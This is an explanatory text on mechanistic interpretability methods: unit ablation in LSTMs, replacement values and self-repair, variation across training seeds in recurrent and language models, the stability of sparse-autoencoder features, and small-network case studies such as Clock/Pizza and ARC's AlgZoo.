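Lakretz and colleagues mention in a footnote that the key findings recurred with other seeds and other training settings. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), an overlapping team, tested this more thoroughly in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They took an existing Italian LSTM of the same size and trained 19 more that differed only in the seed. They ranked each network's units by how much damage removing each one on its own caused, then removed the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten.

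When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, every network's accuracy fell to chance before it had lost four units, and the average reached chance at two. After further removals, the networks usually chose the singular verb. Accuracy on gender agreement, which English verbs lack, also fell close to chance after the loss of three units. The storage mechanism repeated across seeds, with the gates following the English network's pattern in 19 of the 20 networks. But seven of these 19 stored singular and plural in a single unit, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, while the English network used a separate unit for each.

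### Random units and intact abilities

In a sweep over 1,300 units, some unit always has the largest effect, even if all the differences are noise, so researchers need to compare that effect with the effect of removing an arbitrary unit. In this sweep, none of the other 1,298 removals came close to the top two. For the groups of units, Lakretz and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of the same size for comparison. Removing the ten short-range units hurt agreement in easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups did. The contrast is less clear in some networks, such as a recurrent network with 432 parameters in which almost every ablation hurts performance.

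A unit can also stand out from random units because the whole network depends on it, for instance because it keeps later activations in a workable range. Removing it would then damage everything, including agreement. To rule this out, the tests have to include abilities that should survive the removal. Agreement between neighbouring words did survive, but this isn't conclusive, because general damage might show first on the hardest sentences. The contrast between the two units is better evidence. Removing unit 776 harms agreement with plural subjects but not singular ones, and removing unit 988 does the reverse. No single ranking of sentences by difficulty can produce both results. All of these tests concerned agreement, though, so they don't show that the units do nothing else.

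### Selective units are not always important

The number units respond selectively to something and also matter for it. It is tempting to turn this into a rule and to look for important units by their selectivity, which is much cheaper than ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the rule on networks that classify images. They measured selectivity as

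selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers, so the more selective units there tended to matter less.

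Single-unit ablation can't settle whether selectivity is useful, because several units may serve the same function and a trained network has already adapted to having each unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a loss term that rewards or penalises it. In one network, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Raising selectivity above its natural level lowered accuracy in every network. They also checked whether selectivity had moved from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had mostly disappeared.

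There are several replies. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments by other researchers who removed many units together, and whose results suggest that selectivity is mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos themselves cite a study in which removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes hid the loss in the average. They also cite work on language networks in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Class selectivity in image networks is also a different property from selectivity for grammatical number, and Morcos and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other features.

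All twelve of the LSTM's number-carrying units are selective for number, but only two had a large effect on long-distance agreement when removed individually. Selectivity helped the researchers find candidate units, and ablation on sentences with long-distance agreement distinguished these two from the rest.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Setting a unit to zero is only one way to remove it. Write h_i(x) for the activation of unit i on input x, and let D be a set of N inputs. The three common replacements are:

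- zero ablation: h_i(x) ← 0
- mean ablation: h_i(x) ← (1/N) Σ h_i(x′), summed over all x′ in D
- resampling ablation: h_i(x) ← h_i(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D

They can give different results even for a single unit. Suppose the unit outputs 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and the network predicts the plural verb whenever the unit is above 0.5. Three quarters of the subjects in D are plural.

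| Ablation | New activation | Accuracy, plural subjects | Accuracy, singular subjects | Accuracy on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Mean | 0.75 | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Resampling | 1 or 0 | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |

All three ablations break the link between subject and verb. But zero ablation makes it look as if the unit matters only for plural subjects, and mean ablation as if it matters only for singular ones. This is because zero represents "singular" in this unit, so it isn't a neutral value.

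This may apply to the actual number units. In the scheme that Lakretz and colleagues describe, the singular unit stores a value only after a singular subject and is otherwise near zero. Setting it to zero would then put it in its plural-subject state, which would explain why the damage was confined to one number. The unit would still encode grammatical number, but the clean split between the singular and plural units would partly result from the choice of zero. The published sweep used no other replacement value, so it can't show whether this is the case.

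Mean ablation has another problem in the example, since the unit never takes the value 0.75 in normal use. Ablation may put the network in a state that doesn't otherwise occur, and the measured damage then combines the effect of losing information with the effect of the unusual state. This can happen even when the unit is set to a value it normally takes. If the singular unit is set to zero after a singular subject, both number units are inactive in the middle of a sentence, where one of them would normally be active.

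How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the network. In one image network, Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced half of the neurons in the attention layers of the language model Mistral 7B. Its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with means, to 48% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with resampled activations. They took the resampled activations from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, whereas defenders of resampling usually mean activations from comparable inputs, which at least keep each neuron's value within its natural range.

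### Self-repair

A further difficulty in large language models is that later parts of the network can make up for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a transformer with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted token (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

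Removing a unit can leave the output unchanged even if the unit was contributing to it, because another part of the network may compensate. Suppose the output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x = u and switches to u otherwise. In the intact network, x supplies the whole output. If we set x to 0, f becomes u and y does not change, so the ablation makes x look useless.

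After ablation in the middle layers of the real model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the favoured token's logit and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues defend ablation on the grounds that the compensation is usually incomplete, so the method still gives some signal.

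*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes that anything switches on. In this paper, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place every ablation on one scale. If a unit has activation a on an input and a′ on a partner input with the opposite answer, then replacing a with v is a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and a dose of −1 gives the unit its partner's value. In the table above, zero ablation is a dose of −1 for plural subjects and 1 (no change) for singular ones. Mean ablation is a dose of 0.5 for plural subjects and −0.5 for singular ones.

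Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of a signal from −1 to 1 in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that the contributions of later components changed almost linearly. The contribution of a backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would stay flat and then jump as the dose fell. Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the dose. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they were already counteracting the signal in the intact model, and the ablation only removed what they were counteracting. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two further doses well. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of opposing components may differ elsewhere.

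Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much compensation reaches the output in models of different sizes. Their models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go out and John hands something to someone, so that the right next word is "Mary". Certain attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) retrieve that name, and others suppress it. The accounting is exact:

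H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and H is the harm at the output. R is the suppression that falls away, B is the net change in all other components, and N is the effect of the final rescaling of the residual stream. When the researchers removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits in Pythia-410M, compensation came to about 0.55 logits, so the model favoured the right name slightly more. In Pythia-12B, removing heads with the same direct contribution caused about 0.38 logits of harm. A researcher who judged by ablation alone would have dismissed heads that the smaller model relies on. The trend across six Pythia models also appeared in a second model family, but it concerns one kind of retrieval, and other circuits may behave differently.

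Part of this compensation fits Ahmad and colleagues' account, because the suppressing heads are already active before the removal. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of compensation, of which only 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 came from the other components. The 0.51 could reflect more opposition that was already present, backups in the original sense, or both.

Compensation of this kind makes a component look less important than it is, so it weakens any claim that the other 1,298 units play no part in long-distance agreement. It can't explain the large drops for units 776 and 988.

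### Ablation on unfamiliar inputs

An ablation result also depends on the inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other accepts only strings whose brackets are properly nested. The rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which appeared only in an out-of-distribution test, meaning one whose inputs differ systematically from the training data. All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but on the new strings some followed the first rule and others the second.

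Li and colleagues then replaced every attention pattern with a uniform average over the earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5% on average, but judgements of the new strings changed substantially, towards the nesting rule in some models and away from it in others. Across models, the effects on the two kinds of strings correlated at only 0.24. The researchers suggest that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar data but fail to do so on unfamiliar data. They conclude that when an ablation has no effect on familiar inputs, this is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

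The correlation is also low partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changes, which leaves little variation to correlate with. The intervention also flattened all attention heads at once, so it can't isolate the role of any single head. Even given both points, finding no effect in this test doesn't show that the heads have no role anywhere.

Defenders of ablation can answer that researchers should choose inputs on which the mechanism should matter, and then predict behaviour on new ones. The work on number units did both. Removing unit 776 looks harmless on "the boys greet", and its role shows only when other words separate subject and verb. From the small number of long-range units, Lakretz and colleagues also predicted that the intact Italian network could track the grammatical number of only one subject at a time over a distance. It should therefore fail on the inner verb of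 sentences built like "the boy whom the women near the car admire smiles", where it has to match "admire" to "women" while keeping track of "boy" for "smiles". Its accuracy on the inner verb was indeed below chance. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

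## Comparing thousands of recurrent networks trained from different seeds

Almost all the Italian LSTMs stored grammatical number in the same way, but some used one unit and others used two. Whether networks from different seeds agree therefore depends on what we compare. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied this question on a much larger scale in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They combined four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 seeds. This gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: a three-channel flip-flop task, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other.

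### Geometry and fixed points

One way to compare two networks is to give both the same inputs and see how well a linear transformation can line up their hidden states. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first keeps the main directions in which each network's activations vary, usually enough to cover about 95% of the variance. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each network, whose activations correlate as strongly as possible. If the correlations are ρ_1 to ρ_R, the distance between the networks is

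d_SVCCA = 1 − (ρ_1 + … + ρ_R) / R

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related measure that gives more weight to directions with more variance. Both measures treat the hidden states as an unordered set of points. Shuffling the time steps in the same way for both networks would not change the scores, so they don't measure how one state leads to the next.

Fixed-point analysis looks at exactly that. A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the network's update F leaves unchanged while the input x* stays constant:

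h* = F(h*, x*)

Close to a fixed point, the update is approximately linear:

h_t − h* ≈ J (h_(t−1) − h*)

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, holds the derivative of each unit's new activation with respect to each old one. If all its eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1, small disturbances die out and the fixed point is stable. If any eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1, small disturbances grow in some direction.

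The single unit h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1) + 3x_t) shows how fixed points can store a bit. With no input, it has fixed points at about −0.958, 0 and 0.958. The derivative is 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at ±0.958, so in one step a disturbance of 0.01 doubles near 0 but shrinks to 0.0017 near 0.958. An input of +1 moves the unit from −0.958 to 0.80, and it then settles at 0.958 and stays there until an input of −1 arrives. The unit therefore solves the one-channel flip-flop task.

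Three such units side by side solve the task with three channels. Each unit has three fixed points, so the network has 27. The eight with every unit at ±0.958 are stable and form the corners of a cube. The other 19 have one, two or three units at 0, and each is unstable in as many directions as it has units at 0. With N channels there are 2^N possible answers to hold during a run of zeros, so a network that holds each answer as a stable fixed point needs 2^N of them. By contrast, in the two-unit network from the start of this reference, every value of unit a between −1 and 1 is a fixed point, so a small error in a would persist instead of dying out.

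The trained networks had this cube too, with eight stable fixed points and unstable ones that route activity between them. To compare networks automatically, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each one into a graph whose nodes are the fixed points. They measured the strength of the links by starting the network 100 times near each fixed point and recording where it ended up. On the flip-flop task, the graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions, while SVCCA distances grouped the networks by both. CKA gave much the same grouping.

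The fixed points did not always match so closely. On the adding task they formed approximate lines, and their arrangement differed somewhat between activation functions. The simplest architecture kept the sum along one direction, while the gated ones spread it over many. The graph comparison also requires equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers excluded flip-flop networks with an unusual number. These made up less than 10% of the total, but they were also the networks most likely to differ from the rest.

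SVCCA had a more serious problem on the adding task, where a trained network could score as more similar to an untrained one than to another trained network with a different activation function. A high SVCCA score may therefore reflect the architecture instead of anything the networks learned.

### Behaviour, dynamics and weights

Huang and colleagues studied what makes networks from different seeds more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks, with 50 seeds per condition and 128 units except when varying network size. Besides the flip-flop and sine-wave tasks, they used delayed discrimination (deciding which of two pulses was larger after a delay) and path integration (tracking a position from speed and direction). Training stopped shortly after the mean squared error reached a threshold of 0.001 for the flip-flop, 0.01 for delayed discrimination and 0.05 for the other two. Without a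 common threshold for each task, networks could differ internally because some had learned the task better. The final losses within a condition still varied by up to 18% of their mean, but this variation did not follow the trends in degeneracy.

They measured degeneracy, the variety among networks that perform equally well, at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and calculated the loss L_i of each of the N networks on these out-of-distribution inputs. Behavioural degeneracy is the standard deviation of the losses, where L̄ is their mean:

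σ_OOD = √[ (1/N) Σ (L_i − L̄)² ]

This is a coarse measure, because two networks that make different mistakes of the same size count as identical.

For the dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). It combines each recorded hidden state with several earlier ones and finds the matrix A that best predicts the next combined state from the current one. The distance between networks x and y is

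d_DSA = min_C ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖

C can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Taking the minimum over C removes differences that come only from the choice of axes. For example, if one single-unit network multiplies its state by 0.5 at each step and another by 0.9, the distance between them is 0.4. Dynamical degeneracy is the average distance over all pairs of networks.

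For the weights, the numbering of the units should not matter, so the distance uses the reordering P that brings the two recurrent matrices closest:

d_W = min_P ‖W_1 − Pᵀ W_2 P‖

A DSA distance means little without a null baseline, because two recordings of the same network do not give a distance of exactly zero. Huang and colleagues measured this baseline by randomly splitting each network's recorded activity into two halves and comparing them. On the simplest flip-flop task, the baseline's 95% interval was 0.011 to 0.013. Across tasks, the intervals were on average about a tenth of the distances between different networks, so the differences between seeds were real. For the weights, they compared each network with a copy whose units had been renumbered, and the distance was correctly 0.

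DSA has also passed some tests against known answers. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, added different noise to two copies of the same simulated system and then reduced the noise. A good measure's score should barely change. The DSA score changed by 0.017, compared with 0.045 for CKA and 0.039 for Procrustes, another geometric measure. But the DSA score also stayed furthest from zero, even though the underlying systems were identical. They call DSA's advantage on the simulated systems very slight. The result was clearer for recurrent networks trained on different parts of a combined task, where only DSA gave the expected order of similarity to networks trained on the whole task.

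Four factors changed how much the 50 networks in a condition resembled one another:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Loss on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Wider network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Regularisation | more alike | more alike | more alike |

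Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex by adding channels. For delayed discrimination, they also lengthened the delay or required a second output. Fewer kinds of dynamics can solve a harder task, which would explain why the dynamics converged. GRUs showed the same pattern for dynamics and weights on the sine-wave task.

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features from their random starting state. The researchers controlled its strength with one setting, γ, while scaling weights and learning rates with the width of the network. With strong feature learning, the task shapes the features, so the networks' dynamics become more alike, but their weights move further from their different starting points. The average loss on longer trials and its spread usually rose together, perhaps because the networks overfitted the training trials.

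The result for width holds when γ stays fixed. In ordinary training, wider networks tend to learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics more varied. The regularisers favoured sparse or low-rank recurrent weights.

Whether a network's solution is repeatable across seeds depends on what is compared. On harder tasks, the same 50 networks became more repeatable in their dynamics but less repeatable in their weights. SVCCA distances did not consistently follow the dynamics either. An activation metric that depends on the geometry of the hidden states may therefore give different scores to networks with nearly the same dynamics. A metric tied to a particular unit, such as unit 776 in the English LSTM, can't be applied to a network trained from another seed until someone finds the corresponding unit.

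### Agreement that comes from the training method

Networks may agree because the task has only one good solution, or because the usual training method keeps finding the same solution when there are many. Training with more seeds doesn't distinguish these explanations. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to force a different solution. They first trained 40 standard networks per task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On the flip-flop task, a linear map could predict the activity of any of these networks almost perfectly from the activity of any other.

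They then trained a new network with an extra term in its loss:

loss = task error + λr²

The r² is the share of a standard network's activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's activity. Penalizing it pushed the new network to solve the task with different activity. The penalty covered only the activity that the readout ignores. Two networks that solve the task must agree on the rest, so some agreement between seeds is guaranteed.

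One of the new flip-flop networks had no stable fixed point for any of the eight answers, and its activity oscillated instead. Another, penalised for resembling both the standard network and the first alternative, had fixed points at the corners of the cube, but they were unstable. Both were slightly less accurate than the standard networks under normal conditions, although the second did moderately better than them when the noise was high. These two networks show that the task can be solved, at least approximately, without eight stable fixed points. The agreement among Maheswaranathan and colleagues' networks must therefore partly reflect how people train recurrent networks.

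*Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a simpler task, in which a linear network receives a number and has to output it after a delay. Ordinary training from small initial weights finds a network that holds the number along a single direction, which keeps the weights small. A network that minimises its total activity instead passes the number through a long chain of directions and amplifies it just before the output. This also solves the task, but it needs larger weights and is more sensitive to noise. A memory metric that detects only a persistent signal could give consistent results across every ordinary seed and still miss the memory in such a chain.

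### Why the network is the unit of replication

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training method B gives a higher memory score than method A. Three networks trained with A score 0.71, 0.74 and 0.78, and three trained with B score 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. Each score is an average over 10,000 inputs, but the sample size for comparing the methods is three networks per method, not 30,000 inputs.

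But this would find differences even between networks trained the same way. If the scores for single inputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of each network's average is only 0.002. The first two A networks, at 0.71 and 0.74, are then more than ten standard errors apart, although they differ only in their seed. More inputs make each network's score more precise, but they don't show how much the next network would differ. The same applies to time steps, which are not even independent within one network, because each hidden state depends on the one before. Inputs are the right unit for a claim about one network, but testing a claim about a training method or an architecture requires more networks.

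A permutation test makes the consequence plain. If the method made no difference, the labels A and B would be arbitrary. There are 20 ways to give three of the six networks the label A, and we can calculate the difference between the group averages for each. In the example, all the B scores are above all the A scores, so no other labelling gives a larger difference. Only the reverse labelling gives one of the same size. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With n networks per group, the smallest possible value is

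p_min = 2 / C(2n, n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n networks out of 2n.

| Networks per group | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three networks per method, this test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the effect or the number of inputs. Using the same seeds for both methods and comparing within pairs removes some of the variation, but the smallest possible p-value is then 2/2^n for n pairs, or 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six.

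Pairwise distances can also make a sample look larger than it is. Fifty networks form 1,225 pairs, but each network belongs to 49 of them, so one unusual network shifts 49 distances. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trained ten language models per training objective and compared all 45 pairs. It computed confidence intervals by repeating the analysis ten times, leaving out one whole model each time. Its permutation tests also kept models with the same seed together.

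Random controls need repeating as well. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed a random set of attention heads from the language model Pythia 1B as a control, and the test score was 36.05%, far above the baseline of 4.05%. Eight more random sets gave an average of 8.02% and a maximum of 28.30%, so the original control was an outlier. In another model, OLMo 1B, the single control turned out to be typical.

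### Seeds in language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection of this kind that spans several sizes of language model. The collection has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 saved checkpoints per run. Each seed changes the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches.

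Average accuracy was similar across most seeds, but models often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers measured agreement between seeds on two multiple-choice tests using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The final κ was about 0.5. If there were four options and the models chose each equally often, two models would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two of the ten largest models were also outliers, with sudden jumps in their training loss and worse final accuracy. A random sample of three of those ten would have a 47% chance of including neither outlier.

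Van der Wal and colleagues trained separate probes on each model for seven linguistic tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment. The scores followed similar paths across seeds. This shows that the models contain similar amounts of information that probes can read, but they may store it in different directions, because each probe was fitted to its own model. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found similarly coarse agreement across three seeds, with little change in the pattern of CKA similarities between a model's layers.

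Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared individual attention heads. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 50 seeds for models of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for models of twelve. For a head h, let A_h(p) be its table of attention weights on prompt p. They looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other network and averaged the results:

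stability(h) = mean over networks [ max over heads j ( mean over prompts cos(A_h(p), A_j(p)) ) ]

In an eight-layer model, the average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. Deeper models had a larger dip. Here too, stability depended on a training choice that barely affected how good the predictions were. Heads in the deeper models were considerably more stable when trained with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights.

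A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret because any two heads have some similarity, since attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. For example, on a prompt of n tokens, a head that attends equally to all tokens so far and a head that attends only to the current token have a cosine similarity of √(H_n / n), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for fifty, although the heads do completely different things. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, which may partly reflect this drop in the similarity between unrelated heads. They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured the residual stream's stability with CKA, so the two numbers are not on the same scale.

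CKA ignores rotations, which matter a great deal for any tool that reads particular directions. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active items, usually called features, in a large learned dictionary. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained an SAE on one Pythia model with 70 million parameters and applied it to eight others trained from different seeds. In most layers, it did worse than predicting the average activation every time. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best lined up each pair of models. After this rotation, the SAE recovered 85 to 99% of the variance.

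This shows that activations from different seeds have a similar overall shape once we rotate them, but it is weaker evidence that the models share features. In a smaller model from the same study, an SAE recovered 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A stricter test is whether each feature activates on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the rotation raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, so much of the difference remained.

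McCann also found that SAEs trained separately on each model had closely matching dictionary directions even without the rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the Pythia models. This is puzzling because, if the models differ by a random rotation, the best match in a dictionary of about 4,000 directions should be below 0.2. The SAEs could match this closely if they started from the same random weights and changed little during training. Comparing them with untrained SAEs would test this.

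The features an SAE learns also depend on its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's initial weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted two features from different SAEs as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

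Removing the features that almost never reappeared did less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together, these unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so the SAEs seem to divide a shared region in different ways. Recurrent networks can likewise share a region without sharing its individual parts. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how stable features are across seeds whenever they evaluate an SAE.

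Few language models can be tested across training seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 versions of BERT, ten GPT-2 models in two sizes, and ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters that are not public. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses two more families with several seeds, DataDecide and Delphi. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that most models have no other seeds available, and that existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones. When only one seed is available, a researcher can retrain the probe or the SAE as often as needed but still has only one language model to test.

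## Recurrent networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Comparing seeds shows how much networks vary, but not how any one of them reaches its answers. With a tiny network, a researcher can print every weight, calculate the correct answer to every input and run the network as often as needed. This gives ground truth about the task and the network's behaviour, but not about the method the network uses, which most activation metrics are used to make claims about.

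### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They examined two networks that answer every question correctly and found that the two use different algorithms.

Both networks place each number a on a circle at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles and gives each candidate answer c the logit

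cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the correct sum. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the midpoint's direction reveals the answer. But the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart on the circle, which weakens the logit:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

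On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the sums 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 11 + 6 all come to 5. The Clock logit for the correct answer is 1 each time, while the Pizza logit is 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26. For 1 + 7, the points are opposite each other, so the Pizza logit is 0 for every candidate. The Pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. It was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

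Zhong and colleagues used the difference between the formulas to define a metric called distance irrelevance. It is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. The metric was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. They also isolated single circles in the Pizza network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, the 75% might have been taken as rough confirmation that the network used the Clock algorithm.

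Together, these two algorithms cover only some of the networks. Among the transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for future study.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, released them as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely. It has spent longest on recurrent networks that read n numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the inputs 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the answer is the fourth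 position. The equations are

h_0 = 0

h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

logits = W_oh h_n

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The network has no biases. With d hidden units, its three matrices contain d², d and nd weights, for a total of d(1 + d + n) parameters. The accuracies below are for random inputs from a normal distribution.

| Hidden units | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
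|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 units) |

### The 10-parameter network

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. In the hand-built version, the input weights are 1 and −1, and each unit has a recurrent weight of −1 to itself and 1 to the other. After the second number, the units hold ReLU(x_1 − x_0) and ReLU(x_0 − x_1). The first position's logit is the first unit minus the second, and the second position's logit is the reverse. For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0) and the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

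The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are not as neat. ARC first rescaled the units so that the input weights became 1 and −1, which doesn't change the output. It then studied Δ, the second position's logit minus the first's. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, according to which units are active, and in each wedge

Δ = a_0 x_0 − a_1 x_1

with both coefficients positive. Δ should be negative when x_1 is larger and positive when x_0 is larger. The line x_0 = x_1 does not cross four of the wedges, and there it is enough to check which coefficient is larger. The other two wedges contain the line, so the network is right throughout them only if a_0 and a_1 are equal. They differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

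A relative difference of δ tilts the boundary between the two answers by about δ/2 radians in each of the two wedges, so the wrong answers fill a total angle of δ out of 2π. All directions are equally likely for these inputs, so the error rate is δ/2π. With δ = 1/2,048, that is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate that ARC measured. This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas random testing would need tens of thousands of inputs to give a comparable estimate.

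### Surprise accounting

ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting to decide whether such an explanation is complete. If a check had a probability p of coming out as it did by chance, it adds −log₂ p bits to the total. The total also includes any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy given the explanation.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
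| Which coefficient is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| Coefficients equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹, in two wedges | 22 |
| Accuracy, given the above | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The idea is that training can produce only so many coincidences, so if an explanation relies on more, some of them probably share a cause it has missed.

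ARC considers it plausible that 40 bits meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But it did not measure the bits of optimisation independently. The memory used by the weights sets an upper limit of 320 bits, at 32 bits per weight, which is too loose to test the figure of 40. The conclusion that the network is fully understood is therefore partly a judgement.

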